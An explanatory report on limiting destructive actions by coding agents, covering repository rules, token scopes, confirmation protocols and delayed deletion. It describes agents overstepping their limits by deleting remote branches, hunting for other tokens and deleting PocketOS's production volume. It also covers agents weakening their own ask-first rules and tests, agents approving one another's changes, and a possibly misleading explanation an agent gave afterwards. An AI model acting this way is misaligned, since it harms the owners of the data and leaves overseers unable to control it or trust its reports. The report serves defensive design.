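According to GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025), an ordinary bypass is a deliberate act that GitHub records prominently, while an exemption skips the rules silently. GitHub suggests exemptions for trusted automation that makes many changes, such as a migration script. A coding agent decides what to push as it goes, whereas a migration script does the same thing every time, though a team might put both in that category.

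#### Rules that bind an administrator

Kaschimer (2026), in *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets*, argues that the default exemption for administrators leaves a large gap, because in small and medium teams the administrator is usually also a developer. He says rulesets close this gap. They do block an administrator's accidental push to main. But a repository administrator can also edit the repository's rulesets or set one to "Disabled", so a repository-level ruleset doesn't stop an administrator who is willing to change it.

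Nobody can edit an organisation-level ruleset from a repository's settings, according to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository*. Only the organisation's owners and people with a particular permission can change it, according to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*. A repository administrator also can't rename main to take it outside the ruleset, because GitHub allows a rename only if the ruleset still covers the new name.

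GitHub also keeps a history of ruleset changes for 180 days and lists the times someone bypassed a rule. If an agent using an owner's account relaxed a rule and later restored it, the history would show both changes.

GitLab also has protected branches, with settings for which roles may push to each branch and which may merge into it. A GitLab token can have fewer permissions than the account it belongs to. GitLab's *Fine-grained permissions for Git and other operations* lists downloading code and pushing it as separate permissions, so an agent that only needs to read the code can have a token that can't change any branch.

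### What the agent's token allows

GitHub checks both the account behind a token and the permissions of the token itself. A push to main has to pass three conditions:

push accepted = account can write AND token covers writing AND (push meets the rules OR account may bypass them)

The last condition applies separately to each ruleset and classic rule. Agents commonly use one of four kinds of token:

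- A classic personal access token acts as the user who created it. Its scopes are broad, and the `repo` scope gives full access to public and private repositories, within the limits of that user's role.
- A fine-grained personal access token also acts as its user, but only for chosen repositories and permissions. GitHub (2022) introduced these tokens to give developers and organisations more control.
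- A GitHub App token acts as the app, with permissions chosen for the app.
- A workflow token belongs to one job in GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated jobs such as tests. It expires when the job ends.

The next table shows what each token needs for five actions. "Edit the rules" means rules set in the repository, not by the organisation.

| Token | Push to a feature branch | Push to main | Edit the rules | Approve a pull request | Delete the repository |
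|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | `repo` | `repo`, and the rules must allow it | `repo`, and an administrator's account | `repo` | `delete_repo`, and an administrator's account |
| Fine-grained | Contents | Contents, and the rules must allow it | Administration, and an administrator's account | Pull requests | Administration, and an administrator's account |
| GitHub App | Contents | Contents, and the rules must allow it | Administration | Pull requests | Administration |
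| Workflow | Contents | Contents, and the rules must allow it | Not available | Pull requests, if a setting allows it | Not available |

No account can approve a pull request that it opened itself, whatever its token covers.

Fine-grained tokens are usually safer for an agent, but they put several dangerous actions under one permission. *Fine-grained repository permissions* lists managing a repository's settings, access, rules, visibility, transfer or deletion under the Administration permission. If the shop gives its agent this permission to change one setting, the agent may also be able to remove the branch rules or delete the repository.

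Some teams still need classic tokens. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* lists jobs that fine-grained tokens can't do, such as working in several organisations at once. A team can check a classic token's scopes in the `X-OAuth-Scopes` header of GitHub's API responses.

#### A token from an administrator

Suppose the shop's developer is an administrator of the repository and gives her agent a classic token with the `repo` scope. If main has only a classic rule with its default settings, the rule doesn't apply to her account. The agent can push straight to main, or overwrite it with a force push, without getting an error that might stop it.

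If the shop uses a repository-level ruleset with nobody on the bypass list, GitHub rejects the push. But the same token lets the agent edit the ruleset and try again, as an agent with `rds:ModifyDBInstance` can turn off deletion protection. Only an organisation-level ruleset would still block the push, and the agent could edit that too if the developer is an owner of the organisation and her token covers its settings.

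A fine-grained token without the Administration permission would stop the agent from editing the rules. But the agent would still act through her account, so a rule that exempts administrators may also exempt the agent. Giving the agent its own account avoids this.

#### Deleting a repository from the command line

GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, prompts the user to type a repository's name before deleting it, as the website does. A flag skips this prompt, so an agent can easily bypass it.

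GitHub requires a separate scope, `delete_repo`, to delete a repository, and the tool's normal login doesn't request it. If the developer has never granted this scope, GitHub refuses the deletion even when the agent answers the prompt correctly. Someone has to authorise the scope through GitHub's website while signed in as the developer. An agent that has only a shell can't do this alone, though one that also controls her signed-in browser might.

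GitHub's requirement for a separate `delete_repo` scope no longer protects repositories if a user grants the scope once to clear out old ones and leaves it on the token. The requirement also covers only deletion, so an administrator's `repo` token can still make a repository private. HTTPie lost its stars when its repository was made private.

### An agent that deleted remote branches

Deleting a branch on the server takes much less than deleting a repository. Write access is enough unless a rule forbids it.

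Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case adapted from the company's internal log of agents' misbehaviour. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select the old ones and deleted them. Anthropic points out that the request was vague and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Deleting those would not have affected the server's copies.

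A rule that covers only main wouldn't have prevented the deletion of the old feature branches. A ruleset that restricts deletion on every branch would have blocked it, provided the agent's account couldn't bypass the ruleset.

Anthropic now uses auto mode to block certain Git actions before they reach GitHub. The default rules quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, block force pushes, deleting remote branches and pushing directly to the default branch, usually main. The agent may still push to the branch it is working on.

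In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions taken from real sessions and blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't clearly permit a force push. A sample of 52 is too small to measure the miss rate precisely, and Anthropic may have improved these figures since.

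The classifier also isn't on for every customer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that when the default changed in August 2026, auto mode was still opt-in for Claude Enterprise and for customers using Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. GitHub's rules apply to these agents in every mode.

### A setup for daily work

The shop can let an agent write code and open pull requests without letting it merge them alone or change the rules. The shop first creates a GitHub App for the agent, called "shop-coder", with the Contents and Pull requests permissions but not Administration or Workflows. The Workflows permission would let the agent change the files that define automated jobs, including the job that tests its code.

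An owner then creates two organisation-level rulesets, using options from GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. The first covers main, and its bypass list is empty. It:

- blocks deletion and force pushes
- requires a pull request with one approval from a team called "reviewers", whatever files it changes
- dismisses an approval if someone changes the code afterwards
- requires approval from someone other than the last person to push
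- lets only the reviewers dismiss a review
- requires the tests to pass, and accepts results only from GitHub Actions

The second ruleset covers every other branch except those whose names start with "agent/". It restricts who can create, update or delete a branch, and the shop exempts its developer team. The shop needs two rulesets because an exemption covers every rule in a ruleset. With only one, the developers would also be exempt from the rules on main.

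The agent now has its own group of branches. The table shows what happens when it tries various actions:

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Push to `agent/fix-cart` | Accepted |
| Force a push to `agent/fix-cart` | Accepted |
| Delete a colleague's branch, `new-checkout` | Refused |
| Push directly to main | Refused |
| Merge its own pull request without approval | Refused |
| Approve its own pull request | Refused |
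| Approve a colleague's pull request | Accepted, but it doesn't meet the requirement for a reviewer |
| Edit either ruleset | Refused |
| Delete the repository | Refused |

If a user again asks the agent to clean up old branches and it misunderstands, it can delete only branches under "agent/". Anyone who adds commits to one of those branches could still lose that work, so developers should treat the branches as the agent's own.

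The owner can first run the rulesets in "Evaluate" mode, in which GitHub allows actions the rules would block but records them. The owner would then see, for instance, that the second ruleset also blocks Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing software package updates, unless it is on the bypass list.

Several risks remain. The agent can change the tests, so the reviewer should check that it hasn't weakened one to make it pass. Tags, which teams often use to mark released versions, need their own ruleset. Once a reviewer has approved a pull request, the agent can merge it, even if the reviewer expected the merge to wait until Monday.

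The setup also depends on keeping other tokens away from the agent. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent that hit an authentication error began searching environment variables and settings files for other tokens. If an agent found an owner's token this way on the shop's laptop, neither ruleset would protect much.

A developer working alone on a repository in her personal account can't use the team rule, because only organisations have teams. She can still give the agent a separate account with write access and require one approval on main. She reviews the agent's pull requests from her own account, and the agent can't approve them.

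### Limits on GitHub's own agent

GitHub sells a coding agent called Copilot cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers instead of a developer's laptop. GitHub controls the agent's credential, so it can restrict the agent more than most customers restrict theirs. GitHub lists these limits, among others:

- Only people with write access can start it, and it never sees comments from anyone else.
- It can push to just one branch. This is either a new one whose name starts with "copilot/" or the branch of a pull request on which someone mentioned it.
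- It can make only simple pushes and can't run Git commands such as `git push` directly.
- It can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own as ready for review.

A "clean up old branches" request would therefore have a much smaller effect, because the agent can't write to the other branches. The agent also has to follow the repository's branch rules.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count, and another reviewer must approve it. Automations run Copilot on a schedule or after an event. GitHub attributes the resulting pull request to whoever created the automation, and that person can't approve it either.

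This rule doesn't apply to the shop's own agent, shop-coder. GitHub records only that the app opened the pull request, so the developer who gave it the task can approve the result. She may be a good reviewer because she knows what she asked for, but she could also overlook a mistake in her own instructions. If the shop wants a second person to look, it can require two approvals from the reviewers.

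GitHub also prevents workflows from running on the agent's changes until someone with write access approves the run, since workflows may have access to tokens and other secrets. This slows down testing, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators skip the approval. A team should check what its workflows can access before turning this setting on. A workflow that runs tests is fairly harmless, but one with a key to the production database could let the agent's code delete data before anyone has reviewed the code.

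Some teams may also have given Copilot a bypass that it no longer needs. The agent once couldn't sign its commits, so it couldn't work in repositories that require signatures. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) describes a workaround in which administrators add the agent to a ruleset's bypass list. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the agent now signs every commit. Administrators who added the bypass only for signatures can remove it, which matters most if the same ruleset contains other rules that the agent can also bypass.

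### When an agent approves the change

A required approval doesn't always mean that a person has read the code. GitHub counts approvals by account, and agents can use accounts too. The risk depends on which account opened the pull request:

| Who opened the pull request | Who can't approve it | How it might merge without a person reading it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent using the developer's account | The developer | A colleague's agent approves it from the colleague's account |
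| An agent with its own account | That account | The agent gets access to the developer's account and approves it there |
| Copilot cloud agent | The agent and the person who asked for the change | Another agent approves it from a colleague's account |

In the first case, two developers could each let an agent handle pull requests through their account. One agent opens a change, the other approves it, and GitHub records an approval from a different person, so neither agent has bypassed a rule. Giving agents separate accounts and requiring approval from a team of people prevents this, as long as the agents can't use those people's accounts.

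The rule about the last push applies, for example, when shop-coder opens a pull request and the developer adds her own commit to it. Without the rule, she could approve the pull request, including her unreviewed commit, because she didn't open it. With the rule on, someone else has to approve it.

#### Copilot as a reviewer

GitHub also offers an AI reviewer, Copilot code review. By default, it leaves comments that don't count as approvals. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let it approve pull requests, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview. When it is on, Copilot's approval counts towards the number a repository requires, and GitHub dismisses that approval if someone pushes new commits.

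If `main` requires only one approval, an agent could then write a change and Copilot could approve it without anyone reading the code or the review. GitHub (2026) also lets Copilot automatically review pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. GitHub says a person must review and merge that agent's pull requests, but this restriction doesn't apply to a team's own agent.

A second agent can still catch errors because it starts without the first agent's conversation and may notice a deletion that the first had stopped thinking about. But it may not know what the user asked for. If the developer wanted to remove the old checkout page and the first agent removed the live one, the code might still be tidy, and a reviewer that sees only the code would have little reason to object.

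The agent can also influence the review unintentionally. Copilot takes some of its instructions from files in the repository, such as AGENTS.md, and GitHub notes that Copilot reads the version on the branch under review. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them. Suppose shop-coder deletes some old database migrations and adds a line to AGENTS.md saying that the project no longer keeps them. Copilot would read that line when reviewing the deletion, even though no person had approved the line.

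Administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve, and could exclude migrations, instruction files and anything else that needs a person's judgement. In a private repository, they can also use a push ruleset to block any push that changes specified files. Contributors can request an exception, which designated reviewers have seven days to approve or deny. An agent can then propose a change to Copilot's review instructions, but the change doesn't reach the repository until a designated reviewer approves it.

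## Plans, dry runs and confirmation tokens

Someone who approves a deletion needs to see what it will delete, and the tool must then delete exactly what she approved. Many tools offer a preview, but it can show much less than people expect, and the data can change before the real command runs.

### Three kinds of preview

EC2's `DryRun` option checks only the caller's permissions. If the shop's agent is allowed to terminate servers, a dry run returns the same result for an idle test server as for one that handles payments.

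kubectl, the command-line tool for Kubernetes, can ask for a simulation on the server. Kubernetes runs applications in containers across a group of machines. With `--dry-run=server`, it checks the caller's permissions, validates the request and applies the cluster's own rules, but doesn't save the result. This can catch a setting that the cluster forbids, which a permission check would miss.

However, Kubernetes does some of its work in background programs that react to saved changes, and a dry run never triggers them. If an agent previews the deletion of a namespace (a named group of resources), the preview shows that Kubernetes would delete the namespace but doesn't list the applications and storage claims inside, which the background programs would delete next.

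Terraform can save a plan in a file and apply it later without working out the changes again. If Terraform's state has changed since the plan was saved, Terraform rejects the plan as stale. But the state describes resources, not the data in them. The plan shows orders-prod as one resource to destroy, however many orders it holds. New orders don't change the state either, so a plan saved on Monday could still delete the database on Friday.

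| Preview | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| EC2's `DryRun` | The caller has permission | Whether the target is right, and what else the deletion would affect |
| kubectl's server dry run | The server would accept the request now | Later work by background programs, and changes before the real request |
| Terraform's saved plan | Which resource changes Terraform will attempt | The data inside each resource, and changes made outside Terraform |

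An agent with a suitable credential can run any of these previews and go straight on to the deletion.

### Tying an approval to one deletion

A confirmation token is a value that a service issues for one previewed operation and requires before it runs that operation. To tie the token to that operation, the service can use a hash, a short code that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and different data almost certainly gives a different one.

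A full protocol for deletions could work like this:

1. The agent asks the service to preview a deletion.
2. The service lists the objects that the deletion would affect and calculates a hash, h, from the operation, the targets and the version of the data.
3. The service stores h with an expiry time and sends the list to an approver.
4. The approver reads the list and authorises h with a credential that the agent lacks, such as a passkey on her phone.
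5. The agent asks the service to apply the deletion.
6. The service repeats the calculation on the current data, which gives h′, and checks the approval.
7. If every check passes, the service marks h as used and runs the deletion.

In symbols:

h = hash(operation, targets, state version)

deletion runs = (h′ = h) AND approved AND not expired AND not used

The service itself should send the list to the approver. If the agent writes a summary instead, the approver is approving the agent's account of the deletion, which may be as mistaken as the one Wisp's agent gave.

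Comparing the hashes stops the service from deleting something the approver didn't see, and requiring the approver's credential stops the agent from approving its own request. The expiry time prevents the agent from using an approval that everyone has forgotten. Without the single-use rule, a delayed retry could delete the data again after the shop restores it, because the restored rows could match the old hash.

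### When three rows become three thousand

Suppose the developer asks the agent to remove the test orders from orders-prod. At 10:00 the agent previews this command:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'test';
```

The preview lists orders 18, 22 and 31. The developer recognises them as orders she placed to try out the checkout and approves the deletion. At 10:04 a colleague runs an import that mistakenly marks 2,997 real orders as "test". At 10:06 the agent asks the service to apply the deletion.

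| | Preview at 10:00 | Apply at 10:06 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Delete orders marked "test" | The same |
| Targets | Orders 18, 22 and 31 | 3,000 orders |
| Hash | A | B |

The hashes differ, so the service rejects the request and deletes nothing. The agent has to ask for a new preview, and this time the developer sees 3,000 orders on the list.

Whether the service catches the change depends on what goes into the hash. If the hash covered only the text of the command, the hashes would match and the service would delete all 3,000 orders. Adding the number of rows would catch this accident, but not one in which three different orders had replaced the original three. Adding the order numbers would catch that too. The hash also needs to include each row's version, because a colleague might record a real payment against order 22 and leave its status as "test".

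A version that covers too much invalidates approvals unnecessarily. If every sale changed the version of a busy shop's whole database, approvals would be out of date within seconds. The version should cover only the data that the approver's decision depends on.

The service also has to prevent other changes between the comparison and the deletion, or the import could run in that gap. Databases can do this by locking the rows or by running both steps in one transaction. A simpler precaution is to delete the approved orders by order number, so that the command could remove at most three orders, whatever the import had done.

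### LeanGuard's single-use confirmations

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that includes most of this protocol. The system intercepts each tool call an agent makes and checks it against a policy written in Lean 4, a language for writing programs together with proofs that a computer can check. The researchers proved that the checking program allows a call only if the policy does.

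When an action needs a person's consent, LeanGuard ties the confirmation to the action, its arguments, the resource, a digest of the relevant data and the details shown on the user's screen. It rejects a confirmation that doesn't match or that has already been used or revoked. It also doesn't accept text in a tool's output as evidence that the user has agreed.

LeanGuard records each call before running it. If the connection then fails and it is unclear whether the action went through, the approval still counts as used and the system doesn't retry automatically. The shop's deletion service would need the same rule. Otherwise, an agent that got no reply could repeat a deletion that had already succeeded.

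The researchers tested five small and medium-sized Qwen models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The agents made at least 33 policy-violating calls without LeanGuard and none with it. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, including 338 attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation.

LeanGuard's effect on ordinary work depended on how much information its refusals gave. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 68.9% when they were told only that a blocked call hadn't run. When they were also told which rule the call broke and given a hint, they completed 70.9%, which was not significantly different from the rate without LeanGuard. Agents that got the hint also repeated blocked calls less often, and more often obtained what was missing and then made the call successfully.

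These tests don't show how well people would use the confirmation screen, because another model simulated the screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. The guarantee holds only if every important call goes through LeanGuard. On a second benchmark, 13% of the calls LeanGuard stopped used tools whose effects it couldn't predict, such as general shell commands. That is a serious gap for coding agents, so a confirmation protocol probably belongs in the database or cloud service that carries out the deletion, not in front of the shell.

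### Tokens that the agent can return by itself

Some designs don't require a separate approver. The service returns a token to the agent with the preview, and runs the deletion when the agent sends the token back. The agent can make both calls within a second.

Such a token still has some value. A service that recalculates the hash would reject the request to delete the 3,000 orders. The preview also gives the model a list to read before it continues, although Ji and colleagues found that signs of high stakes in a request barely affected whether agents acted.

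A `confirm=true` argument protects less than a confirmation token. The agent can include it in the first call without having seen a preview, so it works like a `--yes` flag. If the tool rejects calls without the argument, the agent learns from the error message to add it.

| Design | Data changes after the preview | The agent chose the wrong target | Agent can finish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| `confirm=true` | Not caught | Not caught | Yes |
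| Token returned to the agent | Caught | Caught only if the agent notices | Yes |
| Hash that another person approves | Caught | Caught if the approver notices | No |

The agent may hold the token in the last design too, provided the service won't accept it until the approver has authorised it with a separate credential.

### Prisma 8's plans and starting points

In Prisma 8, a file called the contract records the tables, fields and indexes that an application needs, and the command `db update` changes a development database to match. If the change would destroy data, the command stops and, in a terminal, asks the user whether to go ahead. Without a terminal, it returns an error that lists each destructive operation, such as dropping a column.

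A user or an agent can accept the changes with `-y`. According to Madden, `-y` accepts only the operations in the current plan, whereas the old `--accept-data-loss` flag accepted any data loss the command caused. If the contract no longer has a "phone" column, `-y` lets the command drop that column but not reset the database.

This limits the damage but doesn't require anyone else's approval, because the agent can add `-y` itself. It also limits deletions to those in the current plan, rather than those in a plan that a person has read. If the contract changes between the refusal and the second attempt, the new plan could include more deletions. An agent would have to empty the contract before it could empty the database this way, and a reviewer could notice that change if the project requires a review before the command runs.

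Before running a migration, Prisma 8 checks that the database is at the version the migration starts from. Each database stores a marker showing which version of the contract it matches, and each migration specifies its starting and resulting versions. If a migration goes from version 7 to version 8 but the database is at version 5, Prisma stops before changing anything.

Madden lists a wrong connection string among the mistakes this prevents, but it does so only if the two databases are at different versions. If the shop's test and production databases are both at version 7, the migration has the right starting point in either one, and the marker won't show that the agent has connected to production by mistake. The marker also describes the database's structure, so it wouldn't change when three test orders became 3,000.

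Prisma 8 classifies every operation in a plan as additive, widening, data or destructive. A pipeline could use these classes to send only destructive migrations to a person. Operations also include their own checks. For example, an operation that adds a "phone" column first checks that the column is missing and afterwards checks that it exists. If the later check fails, Prisma abandons the migration without changing the database.

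A separate feature checks an application's queries and can reject a `DELETE` command with no `WHERE` clause, which would remove every row in a table. The shop's command has a `WHERE` clause, so it would pass whether it matched three orders or all of them.

An agent with the database's credentials can still bypass Prisma. In July 2026 Madden announced a planned service, the Prisma Migration Runner, that would run migrations remotely, so neither the agent nor the developer would need those credentials. The service could also rehearse a migration on a copy of the production database, which would reveal problems with the real data that can't be found from a plan alone. But if the agent's token can start the real migration after the rehearsal, the team still needs a separate approval step.

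### Hints and prompts in the Model Context Protocol

In MCP, a server offers tools, and a client, such as Claude Code, connects the model to them. A server can attach hints to a tool, including `readOnlyHint` if the tool changes nothing and `destructiveHint` if it may destroy something. A client can use these hints to decide when to ask the user.

The hints are the server's own description of its tools, and the protocol doesn't check them. tsdevstack's *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer* points out that a server could label a tool that drops a production database as read-only. An honest developer could cause the same problem by adding a delete option to a tool and forgetting to update its label. The 2025 versions of the specification therefore told clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server.

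The current Model Context Protocol specification, released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show which tools a model can use and ask for confirmation. All of these recommendations use the word "SHOULD", which in technical standards is weaker than the "MUST" used for requirements. The specification doesn't require any particular form of interaction with the user, so a client can follow the protocol and still run a destructive tool without asking anyone.

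The shop therefore has to find out what its own client does. A cautious client would treat a tool with no hints as destructive and show the user the call's arguments as well as the tool's name. A prompt that reads "Run delete_rows?" is much less useful than one that also includes the table and the condition.

In the new version, a tool can also interrupt a call to ask for confirmation. The client gets an answer and resends the call with the answer attached. This lets the server request confirmation of a specific action, such as deleting 3,000 orders. But a client set to run unattended might supply the answer automatically, and the server can't distinguish that answer from one given by a developer who read the question.

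The Model Context Protocol also no longer keeps a session open between calls. According to its change list, a server that needs to keep state now issues a handle and receives it back as an ordinary tool argument. A server could use a handle to identify a previewed deletion. But the model fills in tool arguments, so if the handle were the only check, an agent could return it without a person's involvement.

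AWS's marker for requests from its own MCP servers is stronger than a hint, because a mistake in the client can't turn off AWS's check.

### How carefully people approve

A confirmation protocol works only if the approver reads the list. In its post on how it built auto mode, Anthropic wrote that people pay less attention as permission prompts add up. By August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from its earlier figure of 93%.

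Anthropic studied how well people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers working on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run, whatever the tester chose.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop resembles the habituation that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues measured with dialogs. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

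The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also ran the comparison to support a change to its own product. Still, the gap is large, and ordinary users would have to be much more careful than the testers to match the classifier.

Many users have turned off at least some permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

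#### What auto mode's classifier can see

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't bias the classifier toward judging an action safe. It also removes tool output, mainly because a web page or file could contain malicious instructions.

If a preview lists 3,000 orders to be deleted, the agent receives the list but the classifier normally doesn't, so it has to judge the deletion from the command and the user's request. Anthropic has made an exception for some Git commands that could discard unsaved work. Before one of these runs, the classifier receives the repository's current status, which gives some indication of what the command would destroy.

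When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. If it is running without a user interface, it stops instead.

The classifier tends to mistake something the user said earlier for permission. A token for one specific deletion would also help with this, because the service would check a recorded approval instead of interpreting a conversation.

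In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps, so more people will depend on the classifier's decisions.

#### Plans get more attention than prompts

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people do read requests that cover a whole piece of work. Some of the difference may be unrelated to safety, since a developer might reject a plan because she prefers another design.

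The shop could use this by asking the developer to approve one list of deletions at the end of a clean-up instead of 40 separate commands along the way. The developer could still overlook orders-prod if it were 31st on the list. Putting the production databases at the top, with the number of recent orders in each, would make it harder to miss.

### Dry-run and ask-first rules in an agent's notes

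Teams can also write "do a dry run first" or "ask the owner before deleting" in the agent's standing instructions. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) examines what happens to such rules when an agent can edit its own instructions. In the systems it examines, a model proposes a change to the instructions, and a program keeps the change if the agent then does better on a set of tasks.

One of their two test environments, OpsSim, simulates an operations service. Tickets ask the agent to clear out old cache entries or locks. In the risky tickets, the agent's notes suggest a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. The agent starts with four written rules:

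- stay within the ticket's scope
- ask the owner before deleting
- use administrator rights only when necessary
- do a dry run before deleting anything with a wildcard, a pattern that can match many entries

The researchers tested every combination of rules and counted a combination as protective if the agent wrongly deleted something in at most 5% of the risky tickets. The ask-first rule alone was protective for four of the six models, and the dry-run rule alone for only one, Qwen3-30B. A dry run helps only if the model identifies the extra entry and changes its command.

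When one rule was enough to prevent the bad deletions, removing another caused almost no visible harm. The researchers call such a removal a masked deletion. Tests of the agent's behaviour show nothing wrong, but the agent has one fewer rule to fall back on.

Following the rules also used up steps. When the agent had only three steps for each ticket, DeepSeek's model completed 30% of ordinary tickets with all four rules and 100% with none, so removing a rule improved its score. Because the improvement was real, requiring changes to pass a test of statistical significance didn't help. The program still accepted the removal of the ask-first rule in 15 of 20 cases across three models.

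The researchers then gave the agent a fourth step, which made the rules free to follow, and had some owners fail to answer. The more often this stopped the agent from finishing a ticket, the more likely the system was to lose its protection:

| Ordinary tickets lost because of the rules | Systems that lost protection |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 6 |
| 3% | 0 of 6 |
| 8% | 1 of 6 |
| 15% | 6 of 6 |
| 32% | 4 of 6 |

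A slow approver could create the same pressure in a company. If the shop's agent keeps failing tasks because nobody approves its requests, and the shop lets it revise its instructions to complete more tasks, an obvious revision is to remove the instruction to ask for approval.

These results don't show how often an agent would remove such a rule itself. In OpsSim, the experimenters' program proposed every removal, one rule at a time. Models wrote their own changes only in the other environment, which dealt with using the right person's login details. They rarely deleted a rule there, but they weakened some. One rule required the agent to check whose account it was using after every login. A rewritten version required the check only when the agent was already unsure. With that as the only rule, the agent misused another person's login in 63% of risky tasks, up from 38%.

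Making the ask-first rule read-only while leaving the other rules open to change worked well in the three-step version of OpsSim. All six systems stayed protected, though they completed about 5 percentage points fewer ordinary tickets than systems that could remove any rule.

A read-only rule still works only if the model follows it. With all four rules in place, Claude Haiku 5.5 deleted something it shouldn't have in 70% of the risky tickets.

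## Delayed deletion and retention locks

Every guard described so far can fail if a person approves the wrong deletion or an agent has all the permissions it needs. Soft delete and retention locks can still preserve the data when that happens. Soft delete disables a resource at once but destroys it only after a set period, during which someone can restore it. A retention lock prevents anyone from deleting the protected data until a certain date.

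A delay has to cover every way of requesting a deletion. In April 2026, a coding agent requested a deletion through Railway's API. Railway delayed deletions that customers requested on its website, but not those requested through the API.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database on a Railway volume, which is a disk attached to a running service. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of this data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

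The coding agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to Friday 24 April.

The agent needed a token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains for PocketOS's services, and hadn't realised that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane said this took nine seconds.

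When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the environments shared the volume. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation. A model can give a convincing explanation that doesn't match what led to its action. The guess is at least plausible, because Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance" (that volume in one environment), and the agent's request specified only the volume.

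Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms other parts of the story without relying on what the agent said: the agent found the token on the user's machine, the token covered the whole account, and the API ran the deletion immediately.

The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway's documentation had warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane restored the most recent copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from Crane's customers, rental companies that no longer had any record of them. He spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

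Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing that the data had been recovered. According to Abdelwahab, the API request had also marked the backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up any backups. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used, but the customer couldn't access it alone, as with Grigorev's snapshot at AWS.

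Other customers couldn't count on this kind of help. *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply* describes a faulty Terraform import that deleted a service and its volume. The owner, davidmreed, asked for help and learned that Railway couldn't recover volumes after "user-initiated deletions".

### The same deletion with and without a delay

Railway had already seen this problem on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. A customer's database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reports trying to resolve the conflict by deleting one of them through the API, but mistakenly deleting the one that held the production data.

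A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently. The 48-hour recovery period described in Railway's documentation applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. If antjanlaban had deleted the same volume there, Railway would have queued the volume for deletion and emailed a link to restore it.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway applied the same 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through the API and began delaying the deletion of backups too. An employee confirmed the change to volume deletion when another customer, sungkhum, asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

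### Would a confirmation, a narrower token or a delay have helped?

Crane argued that an authenticated request shouldn't be enough to destroy production data. He wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email.

The main objection to compulsory confirmation prompts is that usually no person is waiting to answer an API call. The prompts would break build pipelines and deployment scripts, or developers would write the answers into the code.

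Having to type the volume's name would probably have changed little, because the agent could have used the same token to look it up. Crane's other suggestion, a message identifying the service that uses the volume, might have worked better. If the agent really believed it was deleting something in staging, a message that mentioned the production database would have shown that it was wrong, though it could still have gone ahead. Approval by text message would have stopped the agent as long as it couldn't read Crane's messages, but a person would then have to be available whenever a script deletes a volume.

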